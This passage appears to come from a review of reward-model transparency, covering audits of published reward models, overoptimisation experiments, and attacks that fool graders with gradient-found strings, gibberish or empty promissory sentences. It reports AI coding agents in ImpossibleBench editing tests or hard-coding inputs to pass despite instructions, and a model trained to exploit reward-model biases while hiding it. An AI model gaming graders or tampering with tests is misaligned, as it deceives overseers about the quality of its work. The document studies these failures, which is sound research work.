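In the models discussed so far, changing a feature never makes anyone better qualified. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption in a model of hiring. The firm wants talented workers but can't observe talent. It can observe a causal feature, such as education, which makes a worker more productive, and a correlational feature, such as a hobby that talented people happen to share, which doesn't. Education is easier for talented workers to get, while anyone can take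 up the hobby with almost no effort.

If the algorithm is secret, workers don't know that the hobby counts. The hobby already sets talented workers apart, so they invest less in education. If the firm publishes the algorithm, everyone takes up the hobby. It no longer sets talented workers apart, so they have to study more to stand out.

Wang and colleagues find that the firm benefits from publishing when education is much easier for talented workers, so only they acquire it and the firm hires only them. When education is only slightly easier for talented workers, both groups study and the firm can't tell them apart, but it still gains if education raises productivity enough. Publishing can even be more attractive when the hobby predicts talent well, because in that case talented workers have been neglecting their education. Workers usually lose when the firm gains, since they have to do the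 extra studying.

For a reward model, answer length could play the same role as the hobby. If everyone pads their answers, length no longer separates good answers from bad ones, and writers have to compete on substance. But this works only if the scoring adapts. The firm in the theoretical model revises its rule until neither side wants to change anything, whereas a published reward model with fixed weights keeps giving extra points for padding no matter how many policies do it.

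Economists have also argued the opposite, that vagueness about a rule improves effort. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) formalized this idea in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. In their model, a worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer wants balanced effort on both tasks and pays a linear reward for measured performance on each. Ederer, Holden and Meyer prove that no menu of published contracts of this kind can induce both types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks.

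Their alternative is for the employer to publish two pay schedules, each favouring a different task, and use a coin toss to choose between them, revealing the result only after the work is done. Suppose the favoured task pays 1 per hour and the other 0.2. A worker who spends ten hours on one task earns either 10 or 2, while one who spends five hours on each earns 6 for certain. Both choices average 6, so a worker who dislikes risk splits the time.

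Under the coin toss, the employer must compensate the worker for any remaining risk. Ederer and colleagues show that some published contract does better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balance. The coin toss does better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or is very risk-averse while the employer can measure performance accurately.

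Attitudes to risk partly explain why a hidden draw helps here but hurts in the results of Ahmadi and colleagues. Their applicants maximise expected benefit minus cost, so uncertainty gives them no reason to hedge. A policy in training is closer to those applicants, because if a developer secretly switches between two reward models at random, standard training pushes the policy to raise its average score across the two. An author submitting one important text to a hidden filter, however, might well hedge.

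Ederer and colleagues also concede that a sufficiently complicated published contract could beat the coin toss. They set such contracts aside because workers would struggle to understand them. That objection matters little for a reward model, because a policy can learn from the scoring without understanding it. A developer who wants balance could publish a grader that scores each answer by its weakest aspect.

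### Where reward models depart from the theory

The bar of 60 works because applicants don't find it worthwhile to raise their scores by more than 10 points. If they could raise their scores by any amount, no published bar would separate the qualified from the unqualified, and the advantage of publishing would disappear. A policy can make an answer longer or more confident with almost no penalty. Training does penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point, but the penalty depends on how unusual an answer is for that policy, not on how bad the answer is. Padding is penalized little because the starting policy already writes long answers fairly often.

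An applicant also stops trying to raise their score once it reaches the passing mark, because a higher score brings no benefit. A reward model has no passing mark, which leaves room for overoptimisation.

A policy trains on the reward model's scores whether or not the reward model is published, so its training doesn't depend on guessing the rule. This removes the main way secrecy backfires in the theory, where people misjudge a hidden rule and good candidates fall below the threshold. Outside developers who can't get the reward model don't misjudge it either, because they train against a different one. The decision-makers studied by Shao and colleagues need published rules to see honest behaviour, but a reward model's developer can sample answers from the policy before training starts.

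Most of these models also assume that each applicant has a fixed true label, which gaming does not change. Training, however, is meant to change the quality of a policy's answers, and the same update can make them both more accurate and more padded. The hiring model is closer to training because studying makes its workers more productive, but it still assumes that the firm knows what productivity is worth. People disagree about which of two answers is better, so there may be no agreed standard of quality for counting a reward model's mistakes.

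The theory fits human authors best. Someone who rewrites an article to get it through a reward model used as a filter spends time on it and may know the rule only from rumours. An AI model that infers its grader's rule from documents or from the task itself is an intermediate case. It can get the rule wrong, as a human author can, but it can change its answer with almost no effort. Only experiments can settle whether hiding the grader reduces gaming in this case.

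## Audits of published reward models

Theory suggests that every reward model has flaws, and since 2025 outside researchers have audited published models to find them. These audits test the claim that outsiders will find problems before those problems cause harm.

### Scoring every one-token answer

A reward model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Because the vocabulary is finite, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) could search all of it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, they scored every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the results. This identified the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without requiring them to guess in advance what to look for.

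Christian and colleagues looked for the words that reward models score highest and lowest. They searched ten models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard of reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Two came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love" and its variants, and the Llama-based model gave its highest score to "freedom". The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model's went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, and the Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear mostly in answers that human raters rejected as harmful, so the models learned to mark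 down the words themselves.

The audit compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. After 1.8 million choices, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among more than 7,000 items on the site. The reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to sampling. For two items picked at random, a reward model and the site's visitors agreed on the order roughly 65% of the time, while two reward models agreed roughly 78% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first and another ranked "Sports bra" first, so a developer who swaps one high-ranking reward model for another may change what the policy learns.

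Exhaustive search is impractical for longer answers, because Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token combinations. Christian and colleagues instead used gradients to swap tokens step by step until the score stopped improving. In the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.6 on its own and 9.0 between pairs of asterisks, which many chatbots use to mark bold text.

### Values inherited from the base model

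*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by many of the same researchers, then investigated why the Llama and Gemma models differed. It used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value, agency (such as freedom, success and ability) and communion (such as love, family and friendship). The same ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did when the question asked for the best thing, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

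The difference was already there in the base models, the language models that developers had turned into reward models. Llama's base model gave agency words a higher rank by probability than Gemma's did, even before any tuning to follow instructions. The researchers also ran the formula for the end point of training backwards. If training multiplies the old probability of an answer by e^(score / β), then

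score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + constant

Any two language models define an implicit reward model, the one that would turn the first into the second. The raw ratio of the two models' token probabilities is misleading for rare tokens. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a ratio of 1,000, although neither model is likely to write it. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. They compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, and in every pair the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama scored "Freedom" above "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

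To see whether preference data removes the difference, they trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then persisted to the end. With another dataset, tested in several sizes, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference. That amount didn't close the gap between Llama and a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen. A pair of reward models from another developer still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

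Someone who had only the written rubric or the preference data would miss this kind of bias, because it comes from neither. The developer might also be unaware of it.

### Testing for particular quirks

Many quirks involve features of whole answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to add it, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so they differed mainly in the feature itself. Four published reward models scored each pair, and three people voted on which version was better.

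The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise, since agreement among the human judges ranged from 72% to 86%. The reward models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as often, so on these questions the preference was not a quirk of the reward models.

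All four models were trained on a public Skywork dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues could check it for the source of the preference for lists. When only one of two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. As in the earlier example of length, even a reward model that learned this mild preference exactly would rank the answer with the list higher in every pair that is otherwise equal.

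Fein and colleagues also tested five reward models for overconfidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. The researchers then took questions that each model could judge correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. The Allen Institute's model did so in 58%, and favoured the user's suggestion 99.6% of the time when the suggestion was right.

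One audit found two previously undocumented quirks in reward models. Moving the correct answer to a different place in a list of options changed accuracy by 2 to 28%. Scores also rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing. This correlation was about 0.1 on average but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, which could matter if a developer trains a policy whose natural style the reward model already favours.

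These audits didn't find the same biases in all reward models. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured long answers, but the newer models in Fein and colleagues' length test did not. The two audits also reached different conclusions about agreement with users. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured flattering answers no more often than people did, but their test used questions of opinion, where agreeing with the user isn't an error.

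Even a careful audit can miss a bias that another test would find. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tests 27 models for social stereotypes. One of its tests gives a short context and compares how a model scores different continuations. On this test, a Skywork model from 2024 picked the gender stereotype in about 64% of pairs and avoided the religious one in about 60%. These tendencies largely cancelled out, so the model looked nearly neutral overall. ArmoRM, another popular reward model, showed almost no gender bias on a test that changes only the pronoun in a sentence, but on the continuation test it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models studied in depth.

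Prompt wording also affected the results. Adding an explicit instruction to the pronoun test changed between 9% and 32% of individual decisions. On a test of ethical judgement, one model scored 39% under the original wording and over 99% when the prompt stated the task clearly. An outsider who published only the first score would have attributed to the model a flaw that was mostly in the test.

### Whether anyone fixed the flaws

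None of these audits reports that a developer corrected or withdrew a model in response. The ten models that Christian and colleagues searched included the 2024 Skywork model and ArmoRM. Both stayed in circulation after the audit was published, and in July 2026, more than a year later, they were the two most-downloaded dedicated reward models in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pool. Some of those downloads may have been for research, including further audits, so they don't show that developers ignored the findings.

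The flaws also remained in the released models. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five released reward models on pairs in which style conflicts with human preference. Four of the five did worse than chance, though the pairs were chosen to be hard. One of the four, a 3-billion-parameter model that both 2025 audits had covered, agreed with people on 36% of pairs.

Developers may correct quirks in their next release. Skywork's second series, for example, no longer favours long answers. However, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible quirks, and found that the 8-billion-parameter model in the series often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

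Auditors have also repaired their own copies of reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on examples that penalized the quirks, which lowered disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Anyone with the weights can do the same, but people who download the original models still get the flaws.

The audits therefore support only part of the case for openness. Outsiders did find flaws, including some the developers had probably not noticed. But they found them after release, when others could already have trained policies on the models. Nobody has measured whether any such policies did harm, so the audits can't show that openness prevented it.

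### How much access the audits needed

| What the researchers found | What they used | Would query access be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst one-token answers | 128,000 to 256,000 scores per question | Yes, if the owner allows that many |
| High- and low-scoring longer answers | Gradients | Not with this method |
| Preference for length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness | About 1,000 scores per model | Yes |
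| Source of the preference for lists and jargon | Training data | No |
| Source of the agency and communion biases | Base models and new training runs | No |

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that the third row holds in practice. They ran the same test using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, though they could only query these models. The models picked the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about half.

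A company could allow some useful audits without releasing its reward model by capping the number of queries. NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano uses 2,048 judgements per training step, so 1,000 queries would not cover one step. An exhaustive search of a Gemma vocabulary uses as many judgements as 125 steps, so a cap strict enough to prevent training might also block that search.

Query access is more useful for finding a quirk than for explaining it. Tracing a quirk to its source required the training data or the base model, and removing one required the weights or the ability to retrain. A hosted model can also change or disappear, which makes earlier results hard to check. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were among the ten that Christian and colleagues had searched, and both teams could work on identical copies because the weights were public.

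### Audits as lists of what to exploit

Some audit papers name a quirk and also provide a way to exploit it. Bharadwaj and colleagues published the instructions they gave GPT-4o, so anyone can use them to add lists or jargon to an answer. Adding a list raised the score about nine times in ten, but making an answer vaguer raised it only about six times in ten. Someone without access to the reward model couldn't tell which of their own answers would score higher after an edit.

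Automated audits produce more specific instructions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that found six potential ways to hack a reward model from 50 pairs of answers the model had scored. The paper calls them "more concrete, directional, and actionable" than general features such as length. Training data built from them made three reward models more robust, but they would be just as useful to someone who wanted a higher score.

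Researchers who audit reward models seldom discuss the risk of exploitation. Christian and colleagues' statement on the possible harms of their work covers offensive words and stereotypes but not exploitation. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have already released a language model trained to exploit reward-model biases and hide that it does so, as practice for auditors.

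How much an audit helps an attacker depends on what is already public. A skilled attacker who has the weights can run the auditors' search themselves, so the paper mostly saves them time. If the reward model is private and auditors can only query it, their paper may be the only way outsiders learn about its quirks.

### Whether a policy would find the quirk

Researchers write the answers used in an audit, but in training the policy has to write a quirky answer itself before the reward model can reward it. Suppose a quirk adds 0.4 to the score and β is 0.1, as in the earlier example, so training multiplies the odds of a quirky answer by about 55. If the starting policy already uses lists in 20% of its answers, a quirk that favours lists raises that to 93%. If it writes an odd string in one answer in a million, the same bonus raises the rate only to about one in 18,000. With 2,048 answers per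 training step, the string would at first turn up about once in 490 steps, so the policy might never learn to use it.

The extra points for asterisks around "LOVE" are more worrying than the scores of code fragments, because policies write bold text all the time. An audit can rank quirks by size but not by how likely a particular policy is to adopt them, which depends on what the policy already tends to write, the penalty and the length of training.

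Audits can also miss a bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that released reward models that didn't favour a keyword in paired tests could still amplify it when used to pick the best of several answers. This could happen if answers containing the keyword also tend to be better in other ways, because paired tests hold those other qualities constant.

Most of the audits did not test whether a reward model's biases carry over to the language models trained on its scores. Christian and colleagues write that it is unclear how the biases interact with the rest of RLHF, and neither Fein and colleagues nor Ghazaryan and Dönmez trained a policy. The study of inherited values argues that the biases it found will affect those language models, but its evidence is the list of words that the reward models scored highest. For Gemma-based reward models, an average of five of the top ten words were about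 communion and none about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

In the *BiasReducer* study, Liu and colleagues trained policies against the released version of one reward model and against a copy edited to reduce its quirks. Policies trained against the edited copy were less verbose and less sycophantic, with answers of similar quality, which suggests that policies trained against the released version had picked up at least some of its quirks.

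## Experiments that optimise against an open reward model

Researchers measure how far a policy will exploit a reward model's flaws by optimising the policy against that model. The best-known experiment of this kind came out a few months before the LessWrong proposal.

### How real quality rises and then falls

Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

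They used the distance d = √KL to measure how far optimisation had moved a policy. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the optimised policy writes, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. In the earlier example, training raised the share of long answers from 50% to 98%, which gives a KL of about 0.6 and a d of about 0.8.

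The gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the gains reverse. Both are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength in earlier sections.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality under best-of-n peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero when d = 10. Further optimisation makes the answers worse than the untouched policy's. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality under reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.8 when d = 4.5 and doesn't return to zero until d is about 12.

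For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of answers drawn:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Drawing 1,000 answers gives a d of 2.4, and drawing 60,000 gives 3.2. A peak at d = 5 would take about 200 billion draws, so that example only illustrates the formula. If β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, or about 150 draws. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

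One riddle in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest proxy score went to a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on gold. Among 30,000, it went to an answer about potholes that beat the sponge on both scores. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

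Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in quality. If the proxy score is real quality plus noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

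Larger proxies and more data delayed the fall, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on drift from the starting policy worked much like stopping early. It limited the damage but didn't raise the quality reached at a given distance from that policy. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The curves don't account for two other risks, that the gold model differs from what people want and that a capable policy manipulates its grader. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a grader and advised caution in extrapolating. Today's policies are far more capable, so the curves may understate how much they would game a reward model.

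### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The same pattern appears when researchers measure quality by correct answers instead of a gold model's scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports best-of-n results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Under several reward models, accuracy rose with the number of draws and then fell.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of quality. Withholding a reward model while publishing its preference data therefore doesn't protect other developers from overoptimisation.

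Optimising against an imperfect proxy does not always lower quality, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount on every answer still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n can't do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways quality can change as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

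They also state a theorem that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point, but it needs stronger assumptions than the ones they give. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score and those in the top 1%. One draw gives a good answer 11% of the time, the best of two 13%, the best of eight 9% and the best of twenty 18%. A publisher therefore can't assume that the curve keeps falling after an apparent peak, and would have to test well past it before recommending a safe number of draws.

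The amount of preference data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in real quality is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and may cause overoptimisation.

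They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity increases by only about 40% over that range, and for the smallest proxy, a formula using log M fitted almost as well. The experiment selected and reweighted existing answers, so the result still needs to be confirmed with trained policies.

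A publisher who states how many comparisons went into a reward model would therefore give borrowers a rough idea of how hard to optimise against it. Borrowers would still need to monitor their own training. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the policy that fell to 501 had trained against a reasoning judge prepared for its task. A policy trained against the same judge without that preparation had a lower peak but stood at 542 at the same step.

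### Three levels of access to the same kind of grader

In these experiments, overoptimisation was a side effect of ordinary training or selection. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) instead set out to break their graders, with three levels of access. The graders were process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Two came from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one came from Qwen, with 7 billion.

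The lowest level requires no access to the grader. The researchers had GPT-4o edit solutions to mathematics problems and compared the scores before and after. Harmless edits, such as rephrasing, changed the scores from the two larger models by 0.04 or less on average. Inserting a false assumption should have removed most of a solution's score, but it lowered the score from Qwen by 0.78 and the score from the larger Skywork model by only 0.15.

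The next level requires the weights. The researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and used gradients to find a string of up to 100 tokens that raised their scores. The string for the small Skywork model raised the average from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised the average for eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's scores barely changed, and Qwen's fell.

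The last level requires only scores. The researchers trained a small language model on AIME problems, using the grader's score as the only reward. The training had no hostile aim, but the policies learned to get high scores without solving the problems.

| Grader | Flawed solutions, before gradient search | Best result of gradient search | Policy trained on scores | Accuracy of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
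| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.24 | 0.95 | above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0% |

Gradient search failed against Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen's overall score is that of the solution's worst step, so a string that helps one step may hurt another. But the policy trained on Qwen's scores reached the maximum within about 100 training steps. It learned to write a single opening sentence that promised a solution and gave none, which Qwen did not mark down because it contained no error. A grader's resistance to gradient search is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to train against. The gradient tests were also small, with only eight solutions for the search and eight for the check.

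The AIME is very hard for a model of that size, and the model's accuracy started near zero. The experiment therefore shows that the score can be near perfect when the model has almost no success, but not that training made a competent policy worse.

To find out what the small Skywork model had rewarded, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest remained after rephrasing, but accuracy hardly improved, so most of it must have come from incorrect mathematics that the reward model scored highly. This test was unnecessary for Qwen's policy, which wrote only its opening sentence.

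Rephrasing had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on the larger Skywork model. The two results come from models of different sizes, but they suggest that style can have little effect on a grader's scores in an audit and still raise them greatly once a policy has learned which style to use.

Training on scores can also defeat a much stronger reward model. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork's second series that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later version of the leaderboard. They scrambled the attacking policy's text into nonsense before the reward model scored it and trained the policy to raise that score. After training, all 800 test outputs scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, averaging 43.8 against 17.5. Random nonsense averaged −3.4, so the reward model did not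 give high scores to all gibberish.

The result has little bearing on ordinary training, because the researchers had removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and a developer would notice at once if a chatbot started producing gibberish. It is more worrying for a reward model that filters large amounts of text which nobody reads. Audits could also miss the problem. In one version of the attack, cutting the outputs from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7, so an audit using shorter texts would not have found it.

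### What hiding the weights prevents

Hiding a reward model's weights blocks gradient search, but people can still train a policy on its scores. In the *Reward Under Attack* experiments, training on scores beat the only grader that had fully resisted gradient search. A company that kept its weights private but let users request unlimited scores would therefore be only partly protected.

Publishing a reward model removes the query cap discussed earlier, which matters more for training attacks than revealing the gradients. Zhang and colleagues used 512 scores per training step, so a cap of 1,000 would have stopped them before the end of their second step.

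Publication also lets more people search for exploits. If 100 independent groups each have a 1% chance of finding a serious one, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Once that group shares its exploit, the others don't need to find their own. The same arithmetic applies to people who look for flaws to report, so extra attempts favour attackers only if exploits spread faster than repairs.

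The gain from repeating the same method is much smaller. Under the best-of-n formula, going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning increases d much further, because without a penalty d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. One group that trains for a long time may therefore do more damage than many groups that each sample a few thousand answers. The greater worry about publication is that different groups will try different methods.

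### Deliberate attacks on three leading models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared deliberate attacks with ordinary overtraining. Most of them worked at NVIDIA, and they attacked three of the strongest open reward models of the time, two from NVIDIA and one from Skywork. They trained a policy to write answers that the target model scored highly and a different reward model scored poorly. They reasoned that an answer is probably bad when two good reward models disagree sharply about it.

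An attack succeeded if the target preferred the policy's answer to an alternative that the judges considered better. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged a larger set. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy in the ordinary way for three times as long as was needed for the best results. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Reward model attacked | Deliberate attack, judged by people | Judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Judged by Llama 405B | Ordinary overtraining, judged by people |
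|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

Ordinary overtraining did much less damage than deliberate search. In a related test with a simulated gold model, overtrained policies often still wrote good answers with small oddities, such as too much formatting. So someone who trains against an open reward model for too long is a smaller risk than someone looking for the worst answer that still scores well.

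The two language models disagreed about the Llama-Nemotron attacks, and Llama 405B recognised far fewer of them than people did. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks fooled the language models as well. This is a reason for caution about every experiment that uses a model in place of human judgement, including those that use a gold reward model.

The attack used only scores, but it needed them from two reward models. Someone with access to a company's hosted reward model could easily use any published one as the second, even if the two had no flaws in common.

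### Whether a flaw in one model carries over to others

Publishing one reward model would be more dangerous if the attacks found on it also worked on models that companies keep secret. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether attacks on one reward model worked on the others. The attacks on Skywork's model transferred weakly, and those on the two NVIDIA models did not transfer between them. Each model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

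This is some reassurance for a company that wants to publish one reward model and hide another, but the method partly guarantees the result. It rewards the attacker for answers that a second reward model scores poorly, so the experiment would hardly reveal a flaw that both models share, such as a preference for long answers. When the researchers attacked Skywork's model and the largest NVIDIA model, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron, so those attacks were bound to do badly against it.

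Other attacks do transfer. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes short token sequences, found using a 3-billion-parameter model, that led a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the same family to rate about 81% of bad answers as good. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many judges from different companies accept some trivial phrases as correct even though they contain no answer. Two leading open language models accepted one such phrase 60–90% of the time. Specialised reward models also made this mistake, but less often.

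How the models are built probably explains much of the difference. The audits found that reward models inherit preferences from the language model they start from, and that several popular ones share training data. If a company publishes a reward model built from the same language model and the same comparisons as its secret one, attackers get something close to a copy to practise on. If the published model has a different base and different data, attackers learn much less, but outsiders also learn less about the reward model the company actually uses. None of these experiments tested whether ways of gaming a published reward model also work on a company's secret one.

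### Retraining on the answers that fooled the model

Successful attacks can also be used to repair the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary answer as better, without human raters. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one.

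The repair mostly delayed overoptimisation, and in the simulated setting it only slightly improved the best quality that a policy reached. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. The whole process took 672 hours of GPU time, against 224 for ordinary training. The repair also can't fix flaws that both reward models share, because the search never finds them. The gibberish attack needs no second model and might find some of these flaws, but Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on its outputs to future work.

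A developer can also collect fresh ratings of the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate that if k rounds of retraining divide the distance d into equal parts, the final quality rises by β × d × log k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 5, the estimated quality is 1.8 after one round and 4.6 after four.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most methods the gains had slowed by the third, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only those from the latest round.

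Retraining of this kind is harder after publication because the developer can see its own policy's outputs but not those of every borrower's policy. Borrowers who wanted to repeat Bukharin and colleagues' procedure would need the original preference data as well as the weights, because each new reward model was trained on both the old comparisons and the new ones.

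## Experiments that vary whether the model can see its grader

An AI agent that writes code can often open the tests that will check its work, because they are in the same folder. Researchers can lock or remove those files and measure what changes. The graders in these experiments are mostly test suites and scoring scripts, not reward models, and most of the agents had already finished training. The results therefore apply to how a model uses information about its grader during a task, not to overoptimisation in training.

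### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built coding tasks that an honest agent must fail. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, in which the agent repairs real software, and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. In one problem the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A harsher version includes both the original test and one that contradicts it. The researchers told agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passes has cheated.

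By default, agents could read and edit the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, but on only 2.9% of such LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, 49%. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised the test's input, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

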